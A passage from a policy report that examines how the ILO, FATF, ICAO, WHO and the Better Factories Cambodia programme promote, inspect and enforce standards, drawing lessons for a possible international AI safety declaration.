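Ratifications of the core conventions then rose steeply. Convention 138 went from 46 ratifications in 1998 to 135 in 2005. By 2005, 116 of the ILO's 178 members had ratified all eight core conventions (Convention 182, on the worst forms of child labour, was added in 1999). Bellace concludes that this settled the worst fears about the missing link between principles and conventions, because most countries were now bound by both. Some governments seem to have ratified because they preferred the familiar system of supervision to the new yearly reports, which are required only until a country ratifies.

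Assistance also changed what ratification meant. Governments had traditionally brought their law and practice into line before ratifying. Once the ILO and its donors offered to help with implementation, it became acceptable to ratify first and make these changes later. Some of the increase in ratifications therefore consists of commitments that governments could not yet meet.

Alston's objection is stronger for trade agreements. Jakovleski and colleagues report that about 68% of the trade agreements that refer to ILO standards cite the Declaration. Only 9.2% of trade agreements cite the core conventions, although nearly every country has ratified them. A government accused under an agreement that cites the Declaration can argue about what a principle requires, as Alston expected. Despite the rise in ratifications, the United States had ratified only two of the eight core conventions by 2019,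 and China four. China has since ratified the two on forced labour.

An AI declaration would face the same problem. Governments might quickly agree that developers should test dangerous models, but unless the declaration also defined an adequate test, developers could choose their own.

### The child labour programme

The largest test of promotion, the International Programme on the Elimination of Child Labour (IPEC), began before the Declaration. The ILO set it up in 1992 with money from Germany and six participating countries: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Thailand and Turkey. The United States began contributing in 1995 and became the main donor. By 2008 IPEC worked in 88 countries and spent about $61 million a year. After 1998 fundamental rights took up more than half of the ILO's technical assistance, and most of that went to fighting child labour.

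IPEC normally started with a memorandum of understanding, in which the government promised to work towards ending child labour. A national committee of ministries, employers, unions and charities then chose projects. Statisticians surveyed households to find out which children worked, and where. Local organisations moved children into school or training and helped their parents to earn more, while ILO advisers worked on the law and trained inspectors. From 2001, IPEC combined these activities into national programmes with targets and deadlines for ending the worst kinds of child labour. The first were in El Salvador, Nepal and Tanzania.

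These programmes supported Convention 182, which the Conference adopted in 1999. It requires governments to act at once against child slavery and trafficking, the forced recruitment of child soldiers, child prostitution, the use of children in crime, and work likely to harm a child. It received 44 ratifications in its first year and 150 within five years. In August 2020 it became the first ILO convention that every member had ratified.

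This record was due partly to money and partly to the subject. Ending child labour does not threaten any government's hold on power, but independent unions may. Even the Gulf states agreed to stop using small boys as camel jockeys, and some replaced them with robots. The conventions on union rights and collective bargaining, backed by the same Declaration, had 155 and 167 ratifications in 2019. An AI norm against helping terrorists build weapons might spread as easily as Convention 182 did, but one that delays profitable releases would meet more resistance.

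### What the counts can show

Since 2000, the ILO has estimated how many children are in child labour, recently together with UNICEF, the UN children's agency. The estimates cover ages 5 to 17 and exclude light work that the law allows.

| Year | Children in child labour | Of these, in hazardous work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 246 million | 171 million |
| 2008 | 215 million | 115 million |
| 2016 | 152 million | 73 million |
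| 2020 | 160 million | 79 million |
| 2024 | 138 million | 54 million |

The number of child labourers has fallen by 44% while the world's population has grown. But governments had promised to end child labour by 2025 and missed the target, as UNICEF's *Despite progress, child labour still affects 138 million children globally* (2025) acknowledges. The figures are also imprecise. The national surveys behind the 2024 estimate represented 60% of the world's children, according to the International Cocoa Initiative's *Global estimates of child labour 2024*, and coverage was lower in earlier years.

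In 2022 the US Labor Department estimated that its projects had contributed to removing more than 86 million children from child labour since 2000. That figure appears to be the entire worldwide decline, from 246 million in 2000 to 160 million in 2020. The department's claim may be literally true, but it does not separate the effect of the projects from that of other changes in those years. Incomes rose, more children had a school to go to, and several governments paid poor families to send them there.

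One project shows the difference in scale. An American grant of $13 million in Honduras helped more than 6,000 children get an education and trained hundreds of labour inspectors, according to Human Trafficking Search's *US is rolling back trafficking protections at home*. A thousand such grants would cost $13 billion and directly reach about 6 million children. If IPEC and its donors caused a large part of the decline, they must have done so indirectly, through better laws, more inspectors and ministries that took the problem seriously.

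Those indirect effects are the hardest to measure. Project evaluators could count the children who had enrolled and check whether a law had passed. But they usually compared these results with the project's targets, and rarely with similar places that had no project, so they could not tell how many of the children would have gone to school anyway. Counting ratifications does not help much either. Between 2016 and 2020, while the last governments were ratifying Convention 182, the number of children in child labour rose by 8 million. The increase was mainly in sub-Saharan Africa, where poverty and population growth may have outweighed whatever the convention achieved.

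Some projects with good evidence of success also depended on other measures. The Solidarity Center, an American labour organisation, used US money to help more than 40,000 Mexican workers organise independent unions, by its own count. A consulting firm that evaluated the work for the Labor Department in 2024 found substantial progress. However, the project depended on labour law reforms that Mexico had made as part of a trade agreement with the United States and Canada.

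### Laws without inspectors

Advisers can help write a labour code in a few months, but enforcing it takes a working inspectorate. According to Rychly, an ILO official, assessments of national inspectorates found that many inspectors have no vehicle, and some depend on the companies they inspect for transport. They often do all their paperwork by hand. Many are poorly paid and trained, and their reports may have no effect because the inspectorate and the courts do not cooperate. Rychly adds that 94% of workers in India are in the informal economy, where nobody enforces even the minimum standards.

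Most of these problems come from a lack of capacity that sustained funding could fix. Buying a vehicle for an inspectorate achieves little if the government will not pay for fuel and salaries. Rychly also describes governments that deliberately limit inspection because they see it as a burden on business. He finds that assistance under trade agreements has worked best when it came with real economic consequences, as in Cambodia, which could export more clothing to the United States if it enforced its labour laws better.

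When the ILO's supervisors find a serious problem, a government can also use assistance to avoid penalties, by agreeing to a project and then arguing that penalties would be premature. Workers' delegates brought a complaint against Qatar over forced labour and weak inspection, and the ILO closed it after three years, when Qatar accepted a three-year assistance programme. Writing soon afterwards, Jakovleski and colleagues could not say whether the law would change. It did change in 2020, when Qatar stopped requiring migrant workers to get their employer's permission to change jobs and set a minimum wage for all workers. The complaint, the programme's advisers and the publicity before the 2022 football World Cup all pushed Qatar towards these reforms, so the programme did more than delay penalties, though it was not the only cause.

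### Following the donor

A donor's interests may decide which problems get attention. The US Congress gave the Labor Department's international bureau $81.7 million for 2024. It reserved at least $30.2 million for fighting child labour and the same amount for workers' rights in countries with American trade agreements or trade preferences. Congress had committed nearly three-quarters of the money before the bureau had compared the needs of different countries.

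These purposes are reasonable, and Congress might not have paid for anything else. But ministries then learn to ask for what donors are funding. A ministry that most needs a payroll system for its inspectors may be offered only a project on child labour in export farming.

The bureau's next set of projects served American interests more openly. The US Department of Labor's *DOL ILAB Spend Plan* for the 2025 budget proposed up to $23.4 million for work in Mexico, $22 million for mineral supply chains in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Indonesia, and $13.8 million for shipbuilding in South Korea and Finland. Its stated aims included countering unfair Mexican trade practices and reviving American shipyards. The mineral projects also targeted child and forced labour, and Congo does need that help. But South Korea and Finland are rich countries with capable governments, so a lack of capacity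 can hardly be the reason for the shipbuilding money.

### The American cuts of 2025

These new projects came after the bureau had ended all its old ones. On 26 March 2025 the head of the bureau ordered its existing grants terminated immediately, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Department of Labor terminates grants that fight international human trafficking*. The fullest account is the Solidarity Center's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), brought by three of the organisations that lost money. The bureau had 69 active agreements on 1 March and ended them all. In its letters, it gave the reason as "alignment with Agency priorities and national interest".

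Gurley reported in the Washington Post article *Trump Administration Moves to Cut Programs That Fight Child Labor Abroad* that the cancelled programmes were worth $500 million and covered more than 40 countries. The unspent total was probably well below $500 million. One of the three plaintiffs, the American Institutes for Research, had about $17 million left from agreements in Mexico worth nearly $60 million over their lifetime. The projects still stopped at once.

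The plaintiffs argued that the department could not lawfully refuse to spend money that Congress set aside for this purpose. In July 2025 a federal judge declined to restore the grants quickly because the evidence did not yet show why the department had ended them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workers Rights Groups' Bid to Restore Labor Grants* (2025). The plaintiffs had also expected the department to leave the money unspent, but it later planned almost $60 million in new grants if Congress did not take funds back, which suggests that it meant to redirect much of the money.

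The ILO ran some of the cancelled projects and had to let their staff go. By late May 2025 it had cut about 225 jobs paid for by voluntary funding, in Geneva and in the field, according to Reuters' *ILO cuts more than 200 jobs as US slashes funding* (2025). The United States also normally pays dues that cover 22% of the regular budget, but it last paid them in 2023. In October 2025 an internal ILO paper called the cash position critical, and BusinessWorld's *ILO could face job losses if US does not pay dues* (2025) reported that up to 295 more posts were at risk. Because the United States was the largest source of both voluntary funding and dues, a change of government in Washington hit the field projects and the permanent staff within a year.

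The ILO had some warning of this risk when the United States, which supplied about a quarter of its budget, left the organisation from 1977 to 1980. The United States returned as the largest contributor, and the ILO came to depend on it again. An AI assistance programme would face the same risk if one government paid for most of it, and a greater risk if that government also hosted the developers whose models the programme was training others to test.

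The ILO has some leverage over a member that does not pay. An American customarily holds one of its deputy director-general posts. The ILO appointed a US official, Sheng Li, in April 2026 and withdrew the appointment in June, when the United States owed 257 million Swiss francs ($328 million), according to Reuters' *UN labour agency freezes US official's appointment over unpaid dues*. Diplomats said the ILO had asked for at least $50 million. In September, ten American trade associations urged the Trump administration to resume its support (Singsit, 2026, *US trade associations urge Trump to restore ILO funding*).

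By mid-November neither step had produced the money. The American debt made up 70% of all unpaid dues, according to El Financiero's *Organización Internacional del Trabajo 'ventila' a EU y le exige liquidar adeudos* (2026). The ILO's management had approved the loss of 120 posts, and the staff union expected the savings plan to eliminate as many as 600 by the end of 2027. The United States still took part in the Governing Body. Gilbert Houngbo, the director-general, won a second term on 16 November and said that if the United States did not pay, he would decide within about a month what to do with the vacant post.

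## Inspecting countries and publishing the results

A donor that pays for labour inspectors needs an outside party to check whether they visit factories, because the ministry that received the money has a reason to exaggerate. The findings can guide the next grant, but they can also give a bank or a foreign regulator grounds to withhold business. A ministry therefore has a reason to reveal its weaknesses if it expects help and to hide them if it expects punishment.

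### Choices in designing an inspection

The cheapest check is to ask a government to report on itself. Its officials know their system best, but they decide what to leave out. Outside inspectors are harder to fool, but they cost more and usually announce their visits months ahead, which gives a ministry time to make things look better.

Voluntary inspection mainly reaches governments that expect to do well or hope for money. Compulsory inspection reaches the others too, but governments must first agree to it and may insist on weaker standards in return.

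Keeping findings private lets a government admit a problem and fix it without embarrassment. But banks, voters and foreign governments can only react to findings that are published. Many organisations compromise by discussing a draft with the government and publishing the final version.

Inspectors can also take evidence from groups that deal with the government every day, such as unions, employers and charities. Political scientists distinguish "police patrols", in which a monitor checks everyone on a schedule, from "fire alarms", in which the monitor waits for someone to complain. Fire alarms take fewer resources, but they depend on people being free to complain. Workers in a country that bans independent unions may need a foreign union federation to complain for them.

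### Does evidence from unions help?

The ILO runs both kinds of check on the same rights, so it is a good place to compare them. *International Monitoring and Labor Rights* (Ma, 2025) uses data on 177 member states from 1985 to 2012 to study the rights to form unions and bargain collectively. The police patrol is the Committee of Experts, which works mainly from governments' own reports on conventions they have ratified. The fire alarm is the Committee on Freedom of Association, which the ILO set up in 1951. Unions, employers' associations and other governments can bring complaints to it against any member, even one that has not ratified the conventions on union rights.

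Ma measured the results with an index of 37 possible violations, 21 in law and 16 in practice. Researchers had coded it from the US State Department's human rights reports, an international union federation's surveys and the ILO's own reports. Serious violations carry more weight, so a general ban on unions counts for ten points, while a rule that workers need permission to join a union counts for one.

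Ma treated ratification of both main union conventions as the start of monitoring by the Committee of Experts. By this measure, monitoring began in 23 countries during the period. Ma matched each with similar countries that had not ratified both, and compared how their scores changed. The countries that ratified improved their laws more over the next few years, by roughly the gap between American and Vietnamese labour law around 2000. Their practice did not improve measurably.

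The Committee on Freedom of Association issued more than 3,000 reports in the same period. Here Ma estimated an equation of this form:

change in score this year = β × (new reports last year) + controls + country effect + year effect

The controls include income, trade and democracy. Over the full period, each report was followed by a small improvement in both law (β = 0.070) and practice (β = 0.113). A country that drew 15 reports would gain about one point for law and 1.7 for practice, about as much as it would gain by repealing one or two minor restrictions. When Ma drops the controls, the estimate for practice hardly changes, but the estimate for law falls to 0.027 and is no longer statistically significant.

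Ma argues that unions and employers know what happens inside workplaces, while governments have little reason to report it. Evidence from unions and employers lets the ILO ask about a particular arrest or dismissal, and lets other governments see the gap between the law and its application. Complainants also have a reputation to protect, and the committee closed fewer than 5% of complaints for inadequate evidence.

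China shows how this can work on a government that has ratified neither union convention. After the crackdown of June 1989, an international union federation filed a complaint about the killing and detention of workers. The Chinese labour ministry rejected the committee's requests in writing, but its director of foreign affairs privately kept asking ILO staff how to handle the case. By 1992 the government had supplied the names of more than 100 detained labour activists and the charges against them. Human rights groups and foreign governments used the list to press for releases, and China freed many of the activists. It did not allow independent unions, however, and has since taken a harder line on labour disputes.

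The statistical comparison is weaker than the Chinese case. Employers and unions can comment on governments' reports in the first procedure, so it is not closed to them. Some of the legal improvement may come from governments amending their laws to ratify, rather than from monitoring. With only 23 countries, the first analysis probably could not have detected changes in practice as small as those Ma found in the second.

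Complaints also tend to follow unusually bad years, after which some improvement is likely anyway. The ILO's reports are one source for the index, and when Ma removed the violations that only the ILO had recorded, the effect on practice became smaller and only weakly significant. Still, Ma found little additional effect when the Committee of Experts sent governments extra questions outside its normal schedule, which suggests that the source of the evidence matters more than the timing. The study gives moderate support to letting outsiders contribute, and the practical case is stronger, since their evidence costs the ILO little.

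### Three inspection regimes

Aviation, finance and health have each gone further than the ILO in some respect.

| | Aviation | Finance | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside inspection | Compulsory | Compulsory for members | Voluntary |
| Who reacts to a bad result | Foreign aviation regulators | Foreign banks and investors | Donors, if anyone |
| Who bears the cost | Airlines and passengers | Firms and households that need foreign money | Mostly people exposed to an outbreak |
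| Source of help | The UN aviation agency and richer countries' regulators | International lenders and regional bodies | The World Health Organization and donors |

### Aviation: a regulator's failure limits its airlines

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets safety standards for international flying. It introduced voluntary, confidential assessments of countries in the 1990s and made audits compulsory for all members in 1999. Its auditors examine each government's aviation authority, not its airlines. They start from the authority's answers to a long list of questions, then visit to check its laws, staff, licences and inspections. The government writes a plan to correct any problems they find. ICAO publishes a score for each country, which is the share of questions with a satisfactory answer.

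If an authority lets an airline fly without meeting minimum standards and does not deal with the danger promptly, ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern". ICAO cannot ground aircraft, but foreign regulators can. The most influential is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has rated other countries' authorities against ICAO standards since 1992. It puts authorities that meet the standards in Category 1 and those that don't in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer checks, but they cannot add new ones. American airlines also have to stop using their own flight numbers to sell seats on those airlines' flights.

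A careful airline can therefore lose business because its government employs too few inspectors. That is unfair to the airline, but it gives a rich and well-connected company a reason to lobby for a better regulator.

In June 2015 ICAO published a safety concern about Thailand, whose aviation authority had certified airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new Thai flights, and the FAA downgraded Thailand that December. The Thai government set up a new regulator and hired British specialists to help recertify the airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the top rating until April 2025. Thailand could afford to hire experts, but poorer governments depend more on ICAO's assistance programmes and on advisers from other countries.

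The FAA has also downgraded larger economies. India was in Category 2 for about 14 months from January 2014, and Mexico for more than two years from May 2021.

Countries tend to score higher on audits of their aviation laws than on audits of their trained technical staff or their record of resolving safety problems. So a government can pass a law to satisfy the auditors without being able to apply it, but the audit measures that gap. It is much harder to tell how many accidents the audits have prevented, because aircraft, navigation and pilot training improved over the same decades.

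### Finance: how a country gets onto the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Most countries belong to it or to a regional body that applies the same standards. Evaluations follow a fixed sequence, which Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, describe in detail:

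1. At least six months before the visit, the FATF secretariat and the country agree a timetable. The government sends in its laws, statistics and other evidence.
2. About five experts, whom other members have volunteered, spend around ten working days in the country. They include specialists in law, finance and policing.
3. The experts draft a report and discuss it with the government over at least 27 weeks.
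4. The FATF's members debate the report at a plenary meeting and decide its final wording.

A country with serious weaknesses may then go onto the grey list, which the FATF updates three times a year. The government commits to an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF sends a team to check the results before removing the country from the list. The black list is for more serious cases, and in late 2026 it contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to make extra checks on transactions involving Myanmar.

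The grey list has no such formal consequence. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that American banks do not have to apply extra checks to every customer connected with a grey-listed country, but must judge the risk themselves. A bank may decide that a small country's business is not worth the trouble, and an importer there may then wait longer for a payment to clear.

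Côte d'Ivoire went through the whole process in two years, starting when the FATF listed it in October 2024. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), the government strengthened bank supervision, made it easier to find out who owns companies, and increased investigations and prosecutions. The FATF judged the plan substantially complete in June 2026 and removed the country from the list in October, after a visit. Prosecutions and better supervision are changes in practice as well as in law, but they don't show how much money laundering has fallen.

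### Does grey-listing reduce capital flows?

Estimates of the financial damage vary widely. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) covers 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. Using lasso, a statistical method that selects the most useful control variables from a large set, it found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was gray-listed. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows such as bank loans all declined. Some money seemed to move into informal channels, but too little to explain the whole fall.

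Using data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list, Lagarda and Verastegui estimated a much smaller fall in inflows, between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also looked for a sudden break at the date of publication, to separate the effect of the listing from that of bad news that had already leaked out, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Only 40% to 70% of the loss came back after a country left the list, possibly because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

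For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, the newer estimate means a loss of $325 million to $650 million in a quarter, compared with $1.9 billion under the older one.

Listing countries may have no general effect. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that banks move money away from listed countries, and estimated that bank inflows fell by around 15%. But that estimate covered only ten listed countries because data were missing. When later researchers included all 47, the estimated fall was about 2% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer methods also showed no clear effect on portfolio investment, direct investment or World Bank aid. Large banks consult hundreds of lists and buy detailed information about individual clients, so one more warning about a whole country may add little to what they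 know.

The evidence on payments is more consistent with some damage. Collin, Cook and Soramaki, cited by Kida and Paetzold, counted monthly messages between banks and found that listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer payments, with no consistent change in the number they sent. Listing probably does some harm to countries that rely heavily on foreign banks, and less to others. Lagarda and Verastegui found the losses concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

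### New laws and their enforcement

Governments act as if the damage from being listed were large. Morse found that the listing process significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. Officials in several countries have said they reformed their rules to avoid the list or get off it. A government that fears losing foreign money may change its laws even if banks would not have reacted to the listing, but this can last only as long as governments believe the threat.

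Countries that pass the required laws do not always apply them well. Nershi (2024) notes in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the FATF's requirement to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked records showed that HSBC's Swiss bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. The Panama Papers, a leak from a law firm that set up offshore companies, exposed routine breaches by banks and lawyers around the world. Researchers have also posed as suspicious customers and found that banks often failed to screen them as the law required.

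The FATF has tried to close this gap by testing effectiveness separately from the text of the law. Its latest round of evaluations puts more weight on results, according to the FATF (2026), and each country now receives a roadmap of recommended actions with deadlines. A government can still prepare for the evaluators' visit by opening a few prominent cases. The researchers who posed as customers provided a better test, because the banks did not know anyone was checking.

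### Health: deadlines without consequences

The International Health Regulations require nearly every country to be able to detect outbreaks, respond to them and report the most dangerous ones to the World Health Organization (WHO). After the 2005 revision, governments had until 2012 to build the necessary laboratories, surveillance systems and emergency plans. Most missed the deadline. The WHO allowed extensions to 2014 and then to 2016, but by late 2014 only 64 countries had reported meeting the requirements. The regulations set no penalty, and many poor countries did not have the money.

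Those claims rested on self-assessment, and governments still complete a yearly questionnaire about their capacities. Deol, Hannon and colleagues (2025) note in *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* that critics routinely question its reliability because a government can manipulate its answers. A ministry could score itself high to please its own leaders, or low to attract aid.

After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the WHO introduced joint external evaluations in 2016. A country first scores itself from 1 to 5 on a wide range of capacities. Visiting experts then review the evidence with national officials, agree final scores with them and publish a report. The government is supposed to turn the report into a costed plan, which donors may help to pay for. Governments can decline to be evaluated, and Deol and colleagues describe the use of these evaluations as limited. The WHO has since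 piloted a review of countries by other governments, which is also voluntary.

A low score does a government little harm, and if it brings in money for laboratories, officials have less reason to hide problems. Good scores have not guaranteed a good response, though. The United States did well in its 2016 evaluation, then had more than a million deaths from COVID-19. Evaluators can check laboratories and plans, but not how political leaders will use them in an emergency.

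Honestly reporting an actual outbreak can harm a country far more. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. A government that expects such bans has a reason to wait before reporting the next variant. Travel bans may sometimes slow a disease, but compensating the country that reported it would make the next report more likely.

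Reforms since 2024 have given countries more help in meeting their obligations but added little pressure to comply. Governments amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. The amendments created a mechanism to coordinate funding and a committee of member states that supports implementation but cannot punish anyone. The Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, leaves even more undecided. According to Deol and colleagues, negotiators removed the word "compliance" and required only periodic reports. The agreement's governing conference must decide how to monitor it, and 60 countries must ratify the agreement before the conference can begin. Deol and colleagues recommend combining self-reports with independent review, and starting before the agreement takes effect.

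### Do lists punish countries for being poor?

The FATF has listed 87 countries, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. When it added Bolivia and the British Virgin Islands in June 2025, the grey list included 12 African countries. Only three places on it were in what the consultancy calls the Global North: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Two of those three left the list in October 2026.

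Part of the explanation is that poor countries do perform badly on the FATF's measures. Its president said in October that evaluators had rated effectiveness as low for 84% of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A country without trained investigators fails the ability condition, and a listing may discourage the foreign money that could help pay for them.

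Poor countries can reform. The Democratic Republic of Congo, one of the poorest countries, completed its plan and left the list in October 2026, four years after joining it. Monaco, one of the richest, took a little over two years. The comparison is crude because their problems differed, but it suggests that a uniform timetable would be harder for the poorer country to meet.

The stronger objection is that rich countries with similar failures often escape listing. Nershi reports that wealthy countries were, surprisingly, among the worst performers when researchers tested how banks screened customers. Large amounts of illicit money pass through major financial centres, so weak checks can matter more there than in a small economy. But a large economy's banks are harder to avoid, and its government has more influence in the plenary that decides on listings. Aviation does somewhat better here,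 as the downgrades of India and Mexico show, although the FAA rates only other countries.

The FATF has accepted part of the complaint. In October 2024 it changed its criteria for reviewing countries to concentrate on its own members, other high-income countries and places with large financial sectors. It now puts the least developed countries under review only if it thinks they pose a significant risk, and gives them longer to improve first. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that two years later members agreed to tailor assessments for low-capacity countries so that they can begin with the most useful reforms.

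These changes keep the main advantage of listing, that governments respond to it, while reducing the harm to countries that cannot yet comply. There is fairly good evidence that listing leads countries to pass new laws, but little evidence that it reduces money laundering. It therefore makes sense to keep a poor country off the list while it trains investigators, and to use the list when a capable government is stalling. The October plenary also approved an evaluation of the United States, due for publication in December. If the evaluation describes failures that would have put a smaller country on the list, and the FATF takes no action, the charge of unequal treatment will be hard to answer.

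## Joining assistance to market access

The FATF can make a government fear losing foreign business, but it has little to offer a government that improves beyond the minimum. In 1999 the United States offered to let Cambodia sell more clothing to Americans if Cambodian factories treated their workers better. The Montreal Protocol went further, with rich countries paying poorer ones to give up the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and members ending trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Both arrangements combined help, monitoring and trade, and both have a reputation for success.

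### Cambodia's bargain

Cambodia exported almost no clothing in 1994 and nearly $500 million worth in 1998. Rich countries limited clothing imports through quotas at the time, but Cambodia had entered the business too late to have one, so it could sell as much as it liked until an importing country objected. In 1998 American clothing manufacturers asked for limits on Cambodian imports, and American labour groups asked their government to investigate abuses in Cambodian factories.

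The United States and Cambodia addressed both complaints in a textile agreement they signed in January 1999. It capped American imports of the 12 largest categories of Cambodian clothing. According to Robertson (2020), in *Pioneering a New Approach to Improving Working Conditions in Developing Countries*, it also offered to raise the caps by up to 14% a year if factory conditions improved. Earlier American trade programmes had mostly threatened to take away benefits a country already had, whereas this agreement required factories to improve each year before the caps were raised.

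Officials met twice a year to set goals that Cambodia could reach in six to twelve months. Polaski (2005), who led the American side at some of these meetings, recounts in *Combining Global and Local Forces* that many of the goals were to introduce regulations that Cambodia lacked, such as a procedure for a union to prove that it represented a factory's workers. American officials and the ILO helped draft them. One regulation set up an arbitration council, which took 28 cases in its first ten months and resolved 85% of the disputes.

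### Who should inspect?

The Americans needed to know what was happening inside the factories, and Cambodia's labour inspectors were a poor source. The average civil servant earned $28 a month, while the minimum wage in a clothing factory was $45. Inspectors took second jobs, and many took bribes.

The ILO proposed to train these inspectors and leave the inspections to the government. The United States wanted the ILO to do the inspecting itself, and to cover union rights as well as wages and safety. Training would have addressed the inspectors' lack of skill, but their government would still have gained from a favourable report. The ILO hesitated because it had only examined governments, never private workplaces. It eventually agreed to inspect for an interim period while it built up the Cambodian inspectorate.

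When Polaski wrote, the plan was for a Cambodian body to take over in 2009, but in 2026 the ILO still runs the programme, now called Better Factories Cambodia. The programme gave Cambodia credible inspections much sooner than training could have, but it has not given the country its own inspection service.

The ILO hired eight Cambodian monitors and paid them well enough that they had little reason to risk their jobs for a bribe. The first three years of inspections cost about $2.1 million, or roughly $3.50 per worker per year. Polaski valued the 2002 quota increase alone at $56 million in extra exports, about 80 times the yearly cost of the inspections. This ratio uses sales rather than profits and assumes that factories filled the whole increase, but the reward was clearly large compared with the cost.

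Originally, factories could choose whether to let the monitors in, but the larger quota went to the country as a whole, so a factory that stayed out would avoid the cost of improving and still share the reward. The American quota gave the Cambodian government a reason to threaten such factories with a penalty. In March 2001 the government made registration with the programme a condition of getting an export licence, and nearly every exporter registered.

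The United States raised the quotas by 9% for 2000 and again for 2001, before the ILO had reported anything. After the two governments extended the agreement, the United States granted increases of 9%, 12% and 18% for the next three years, the last of which exceeded the original ceiling. By mid-2004 the monitors had returned to 121 factories, and about 69% of these had made at least a third of the suggested changes. Nearly all had corrected some of their problems with wages, but about a quarter had corrected none of their problems with union rights.

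### When the incentives changed

The arrangement then lost two of its parts at different times, and one of them came back.

| Period | Larger quota as a reward | Public results for named factories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001–2004 | Yes | Yes, after a second visit |
| 2005 to November 2006 | No | Yes |
| November 2006 to 2013 | No | No |
| From 2014 | No | Yes, on selected issues |

The worldwide quota system expired at the end of 2004, and the American reward ended with it. The Cambodian government and the manufacturers asked the ILO to stay because they thought foreign brands valued the inspections. Nike had left Cambodia after a BBC programme reported child labour at a supplier, and it returned once the ILO was inspecting. Polaski notes that between 1999 and 2002, Cambodia's exports of quota-free clothing to the United States rose by 302%, compared with 45% for clothing under quota. She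 takes this as a sign that buyers wanted inspected factories, but the evidence is weak because a cap on some products encourages factories to make others, and the uncapped exports started from a small base.

Exports kept growing after 2005. The inspections may again have helped, but importing countries also kept temporary limits on Cambodia's main competitors, China and Viet Nam, for two or three more years.

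The records cannot be used to tell whether factories treated workers worse after the reward ended, because they lack a proper baseline for comparison. The monitors made full inspections of 119 factories in 2001 and 2002. For the next two years they checked only the problems they had already found, and the data for 2005 contain just 25 visits.

The end of publication is easier to study. In November 2006, under pressure from factories, the programme stopped naming those that broke the rules. Managers still received their own reports, and buyers could subscribe to them. Ang, Brown and colleagues, in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*, used 1,154 inspections of 363 factories between 2001 and 2008. At each visit, monitors recorded whether the factory met about 405 requirements, from paying overtime correctly to keeping the exits open. These are the average shares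 of requirements met:

| | First visit | Second visit | Third visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| While the programme named factories | 82.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| After it stopped | 88.3% | 88.4% | 89.2% |

Factories improved by 2.3 percentage points between the first and second visits while the programme named them, and by 0.1 points after it stopped. The later group started from a higher level and had fewer easy problems left to fix, which probably explains part of the difference.

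Ang and colleagues tried to allow for this with a regression. Their main estimate is that a factory was 25 percentage points more likely to meet a given requirement for the first time while the programme was naming factories. That figure is hard to take at face value because most visits in those years were first visits, when every requirement a factory already met counted as newly met. When they looked at each visit separately, publication still had a large effect at the second visit. The effect at the third visit was smaller, and it disappeared when they left out the earliest factories.

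Factories also complied more when their main buyer was sensitive about its reputation, which Ang and colleagues judged by whether the buyer published material on its social responsibility. These factories met about 4 percentage points more of the requirements than the others did. After November 2006 they kept improving, but more slowly. The other factories slipped back, though not to where they had started.

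Brown, Dehejia and Robertson (2016), in *Laws, Costs, Norms, and Learning*, considered three explanations for how factories behaved once nobody was watching. If decent conditions only cost money, factories should have dropped them. If good conditions had become a norm, hardly any factory should have backslid. If managers had learned that some changes paid for themselves, they should have kept those and dropped the rest. Using 2,113 visits to 446 factories, Brown and colleagues looked for requirements that a factory had failed, then met, then failed again. This backsliding rose just after November 2006, but most improvements lasted, which fits the third explanation best. Factories that had improved between their first two visits were also less likely to close later.

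The evidence for learning is only suggestive. A good manager may both treat workers well and keep a factory open, and factories were never completely unobserved, because monitors kept visiting and many buyers kept reading their reports. Brown and colleagues also state that they did not test the effect of the trade agreement itself.

The programme decided in 2013 to name factories again, and its public database opened in March 2014. Better Factories Cambodia explains that a factory can appear in the database only after two assessments. According to its presentation on the scheme, officials from two ministries join the monitors on visits to the worst performers, and a factory about to appear for the first time gets one chance to improve within 60 days. Robertson found that compliance with the most important requirements improved after the programme resumed naming factories.

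### An experiment with the timing of inspections

Antolin, Babbitt and colleagues ran a field experiment between 2015 and 2018, reported in *Is Social Compliance Win-Win for Workers and Firms?* (2020). Every exporting factory had to accept inspections, so the researchers randomised the timing of inspections rather than which factories joined the programme. For 57 factories that had recently joined, they drew lots to decide whether the next inspection would come 11 or 15 months after the last one, and when a second survey of workers would take place. At any given date, some factories had just had an inspection and similar ones were still waiting.

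After a factory's first inspection, the average working week fell by 5.8 hours from about 64 hours. Almost all of the reduction was in overtime. Effective hourly pay rose by 37 cents, or 41%, from 91 cents, while weekly pay showed no statistically significant change.

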